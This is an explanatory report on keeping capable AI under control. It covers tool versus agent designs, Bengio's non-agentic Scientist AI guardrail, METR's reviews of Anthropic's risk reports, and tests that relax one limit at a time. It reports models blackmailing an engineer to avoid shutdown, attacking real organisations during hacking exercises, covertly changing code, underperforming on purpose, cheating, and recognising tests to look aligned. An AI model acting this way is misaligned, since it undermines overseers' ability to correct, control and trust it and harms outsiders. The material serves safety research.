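In 2011, Holden Karnofsky proposed building advanced AI as a tool, which works out which action would score best and displays it, with an explanation, for a person to consider. An agent would carry out that action itself. He argued that programmers can choose the tool version because most software keeps choosing an action separate from carrying it out, and that a tool would be far safer than an agent and still extremely useful.

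Gwern's essay argues that such tools will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. People mostly want results, not advice. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. A competitor who removes the overseer doesn't have this limit. The overseer may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games.

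The other reason is that acting helps a system learn and think. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a question. A medical trial that adapts to its results can sometimes stop after enrolling a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to communicate, so it can match any tool and beat it wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent can learn when not to act.

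The proof concerns how well a system scores on its own objective. If that objective is a flawed proxy, an agent can outscore a tool and still be worse for its owner, as when d became available in the four-action example. But the owner may not notice until later, and a competitor's agent may win customers in the meantime, so this reply does little to weaken the economic argument.

Following a tool's advice can also turn the tool into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner controls. The AI itself is one of the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act, much as a satisficer might build a maximiser.

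The economic argument has held up well. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents. The argument about intelligence is less settled. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting text that people have written, without acting on anything, but reinforcement learning then makes them better at long tasks.

### Scientist AI

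LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. According to the 2025 proposal, dangerous agency combines intelligence, goals, and the ability to affect the world, and removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two.

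The proposed system estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Each question has a single correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer based on the effects it would have.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed this into a formal argument. Two requirements on training are central to it:

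- The data must distinguish claims from facts. A record would not state that a bridge is safe, but that a certain newspaper called it safe on a certain date. The predictor then has to work out whether the claim is true, instead of learning to repeat what people write.
- Training must never reward a prediction for its consequences. The objective depends only on a fixed set of data and the starting assumptions, so no result of using a prediction feeds back into training.

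The second requirement has the same purpose as the counterfactual oracle's erasures. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a system that already had preferences, whereas Bengio and colleagues hope to prevent the system from developing them at all.

Ordinary software around the predictor supplies whatever agency a task needs, and the predictor checks each proposed action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of software that proposes installing a patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to cause harm, and the system blocks it if the risk is too far above that of doing nothing. The complete system is then an agent, and the predictor acts as a shield that uses a learned model instead of a hand-written one.

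Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this check. They argue that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and that such patterns are rare among possible predictors and not favoured by training. If a disaster required 20 wrong answers, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. If a single misconception could cause all of them, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on whether large errors share causes. Their proof also does not cover harm from mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power.

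They also exclude deliberate misuse. The 2025 proposal warns that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and then doing it. The 2026 paper states what the step separating claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished method for it. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, and by September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany had provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products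 in 2027, starting with a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' AI systems.

Gwern's argument about intelligence also matters most for a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because otherwise the agent could find ways round it. If acting makes systems learn faster, a predictor that never acts will tend to fall behind the agents it is supposed to supervise. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor can, without being an agent, design good experiments for people to run, and that more computing power will bring its estimates closer to the correct ones.

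## What does this mean for keeping capable systems under control?

A company that calls its AI system safe may mean that the system could not cause a disaster, or that it would not. The first claim relies on limits in the system's action set, world model or search capacity, so that it has no means of doing the harm, doesn't know how, or isn't good enough at finding a way. The second relies on the system's objective, which would lead it to choose something else even though it could do the harm. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) similarly distinguishes controlling an AI's options from controlling its motivations.

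Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle is safe because it is unable to give any answer outside a short list. Their counterfactual oracle can write anything, so its safety depends on what it is disposed to write.

Most claims about real systems combine the two kinds of argument, so it helps to know how much of the conclusion depends on each.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) keeps arguments from inability fairly separate from arguments from disposition. Its section on misalignment claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an argument from inability. It also claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing, which is an argument from disposition. Further claims about safeguards, such as isolated environments and reviews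 of code changes, belong with inability because these safeguards limit what a misaligned model could bring about.

Anthropic supports the claim about disposition with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its knowledge of how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they make it "very unlikely". This stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four are largely independent, but less so if they share a weakness, for instance if both earlier and current models behaved well because they recognised the tests.

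In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the evaluation group METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, and that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

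METR did not conclude that the models were misaligned. The models may have had excellent aims, but the evidence for that was too weak to support METR's conclusion without also relying on the models' inability.

The doubt about detection also affects how much a favourable result should reassure us. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and an assessment reports low risk in 95% of low-risk cases. If it wrongly reports low risk in 10% of high-risk cases, a favourable report lowers our estimate from 10% to about 1%. If it wrongly reports low risk in 80% of high-risk cases, a favourable report lowers our estimate only to about 9%.

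The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had raised a similar doubt in its March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened their results. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence, but it covers only the tools and tasks people had given the model by then.

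### Three asymmetries between options and aims

Anyone with access can read a list of permissions before a system runs, but developers have to infer a trained objective from the system's behaviour, its explanations and whatever they can make out of its internal activity. Even knowing the last stage of training may not be enough to identify the objective. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the specification in the earlier documents.

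A system's explanations may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

A list of permissions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that were told in their prompts that they had no internet connection when they did. But a tester can check for a connection by trying to use it, and no check on an objective is as direct. This advantage in checking is smaller when a system has many tools, because the list gives only the nominal action set.

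Limits that come from weak search can also disappear without any change to the design. If a developer replaces a model with its successor but keeps the same tools, instructions and safeguards, the successor may find a route that the old model missed. This is probably why blocking the web and the project's history lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by far more points than Opus 4.6's in Cursor's study.

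Suppose there is a 2% chance that a system could cause a particular disaster, and a 10% chance that it would if it could. If the two are independent, the risk is 0.2%. If its successor has a 50% chance of being able to cause the disaster and the same 10% chance of doing so if able, the risk is 5%, or 25 times as high. A review that agreed the first system was low risk is therefore little evidence about the second, unless the reviewers also stated how much of their judgement rested on the first system's inability to cause the disaster.

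It is becoming harder to show what a model cannot do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities without developing more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale, like those Pan and colleagues found in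 simulations, as a limitation of its own risk assessment.

The remaining asymmetry is that a new tool enlarges the action set as soon as somebody installs it, but the model keeps the objective it got from training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But in tests with fictional scenarios where Claude 4 could act through tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

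Kutasov and colleagues now attribute this behaviour largely to the gap in safety training, though they also considered whether other parts of training had encouraged it. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned from predicting text, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Another is that safety improved faster when Anthropic added tool descriptions to some training conversations, even though the tools were of no use in them.

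### Broad values instead of narrow goals

Omohundro's chess robot would rob a bank because its objective gives no weight to anything except chess. Developers can instead try to give a system broad values, so that harm to people counts against a plan even if nobody foresaw the plan. In the example with four actions, scoring the optimiser on the true values stopped it from choosing d, but penalising c did not.

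Anthropic takes this approach with Claude. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends the model to have, and plays a central part in training. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

*Teaching Claude Why* compares ways of training such values. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used "honeypots", fictional situations in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can stop an engineer from wiping it by threatening to reveal his affair. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often, on average, Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option after training on different examples. A token is a word or part of a word.

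| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI resists and explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The AI did the right thing in all the examples of temptation, but the examples that worked best also included its reasons. To produce them, the researchers told the model to think carefully about matters such as honesty and human oversight while it wrote its answers. They then removed these instructions and trained the new model only on the answers.

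The advice examples were the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They worked with about a twenty-eighth as much text, but only when the answers were good. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

Results on the honeypots alone could be misleading. Training on similar temptations improved those results without reducing misbehaviour in a separate automated assessment, whereas training on the advice examples did better on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on artificial honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training directly on a test can therefore stop the test from detecting misbehaviour without reducing that misbehaviour much.

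In another experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well in situations that didn't involve blackmail, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, though the researchers used training tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and in the experiments on gpt-oss-20b, character training did not prevent such learning.

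Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the company's models, gave a less encouraging account. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious method transferred badly, and they reported the ones that transferred best. Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but in the 2026 incidents later models still attacked real organisations to finish hacking exercises. Some of the models believed their targets were simulated, so the incidents were not a simple repeat of the blackmail problem. They do suggest that learning not to blackmail had not made the models careful enough about outsiders. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues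 describe four more kinds of failure in simulated settings, including agents that covertly changed code and agents that helped users commit fraud.

Broad values would be especially useful when a system acquires a tool nobody planned for, since they don't depend on a list of forbidden acts. That also makes them hard to verify, because a developer would need to know how they apply in situations nobody has tested.

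### Relaxing one limit at a time

The test for binding limits can also serve as an evaluation method, if testers apply it in a setting where nothing the system does can cause harm. Earlier experiments have each done a version of this:

| Limit | What the tester changes | Result in an earlier experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Action set | Makes more actions available | Without their mask, Huang and Ontañón's agents directed about 150 commands per game at invalid units on the largest map |
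| World model | Corrects a false belief | Anthropic's internal research model always stopped once its reasoning included a statement that the target was real |
| Search capacity | Allows more reasoning | Opus 4.8's score depended more on open access at its two highest effort settings |
| Objective | Drops an instruction | GPT-6 Astra's cheating score was 47% without a reminder to submit its own work and 4% with it |

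Dropping an instruction changes only the stated objective. To test the trained objective, a developer would have to train a second version of the model and compare the two, which costs much more.

In a safety test, an important part of the system's world model is whether it represents the situation as a test. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misalignment on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The method only partly suppressed this recognition, so the rate could have been higher still if the model had not recognised the tests at all.

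Relaxing search capacity has a similar complication, because a system might do badly at a task on purpose. *All Publications*, a list of research by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, summarises a study in which further training reliably restored the full performance of models that had been underperforming deliberately. But the training also improved models that had not been underperforming. A jump in performance after such training therefore shows that the model can now do more, but doesn't show that it was underperforming on purpose before. An argument that a system is unable to do something should use the higher score.

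Because safeguards can overlap, testers also need to relax limits in combination. Four limits, each either in place or relaxed, give 16 combinations, and varying how far each is relaxed adds more. Each combination needs many runs. If a system misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 3%, which would mean 30,000 incidents in a million uses. A system with that rate would pass all 100 runs about one time in 20.

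All this work is necessary because a system's good behaviour under restriction is little evidence of how it would behave without it. When d is out of reach, a system that would take d and a system that would refuse it both choose b, so we cannot tell them apart however many times we watch them choose. Bad behaviour under restriction is more informative. The agents that kept searching for known fixes after Gui had removed them revealed something about their disposition, even though they found nothing. An agent that does not search may be honest, or may have realised that there is nothing to find.

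Relaxation tests reduce this uncertainty but cannot remove it. Carlsmith calls situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". A safe test is never one of these, however convincing it looks to the system, because the tester has made sure it cannot cause harm. Developers therefore have to infer how a system would behave in dangerous situations from how it behaves in safe ones, and the poor generalisation Lindsey describes makes that inference unreliable.

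Outsiders can seldom check how well a company has made the inference. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own views. For a relaxation test, that would mean reporting which limits the testers relaxed and how far, how many runs they made, and how often the system's behaviour changed.
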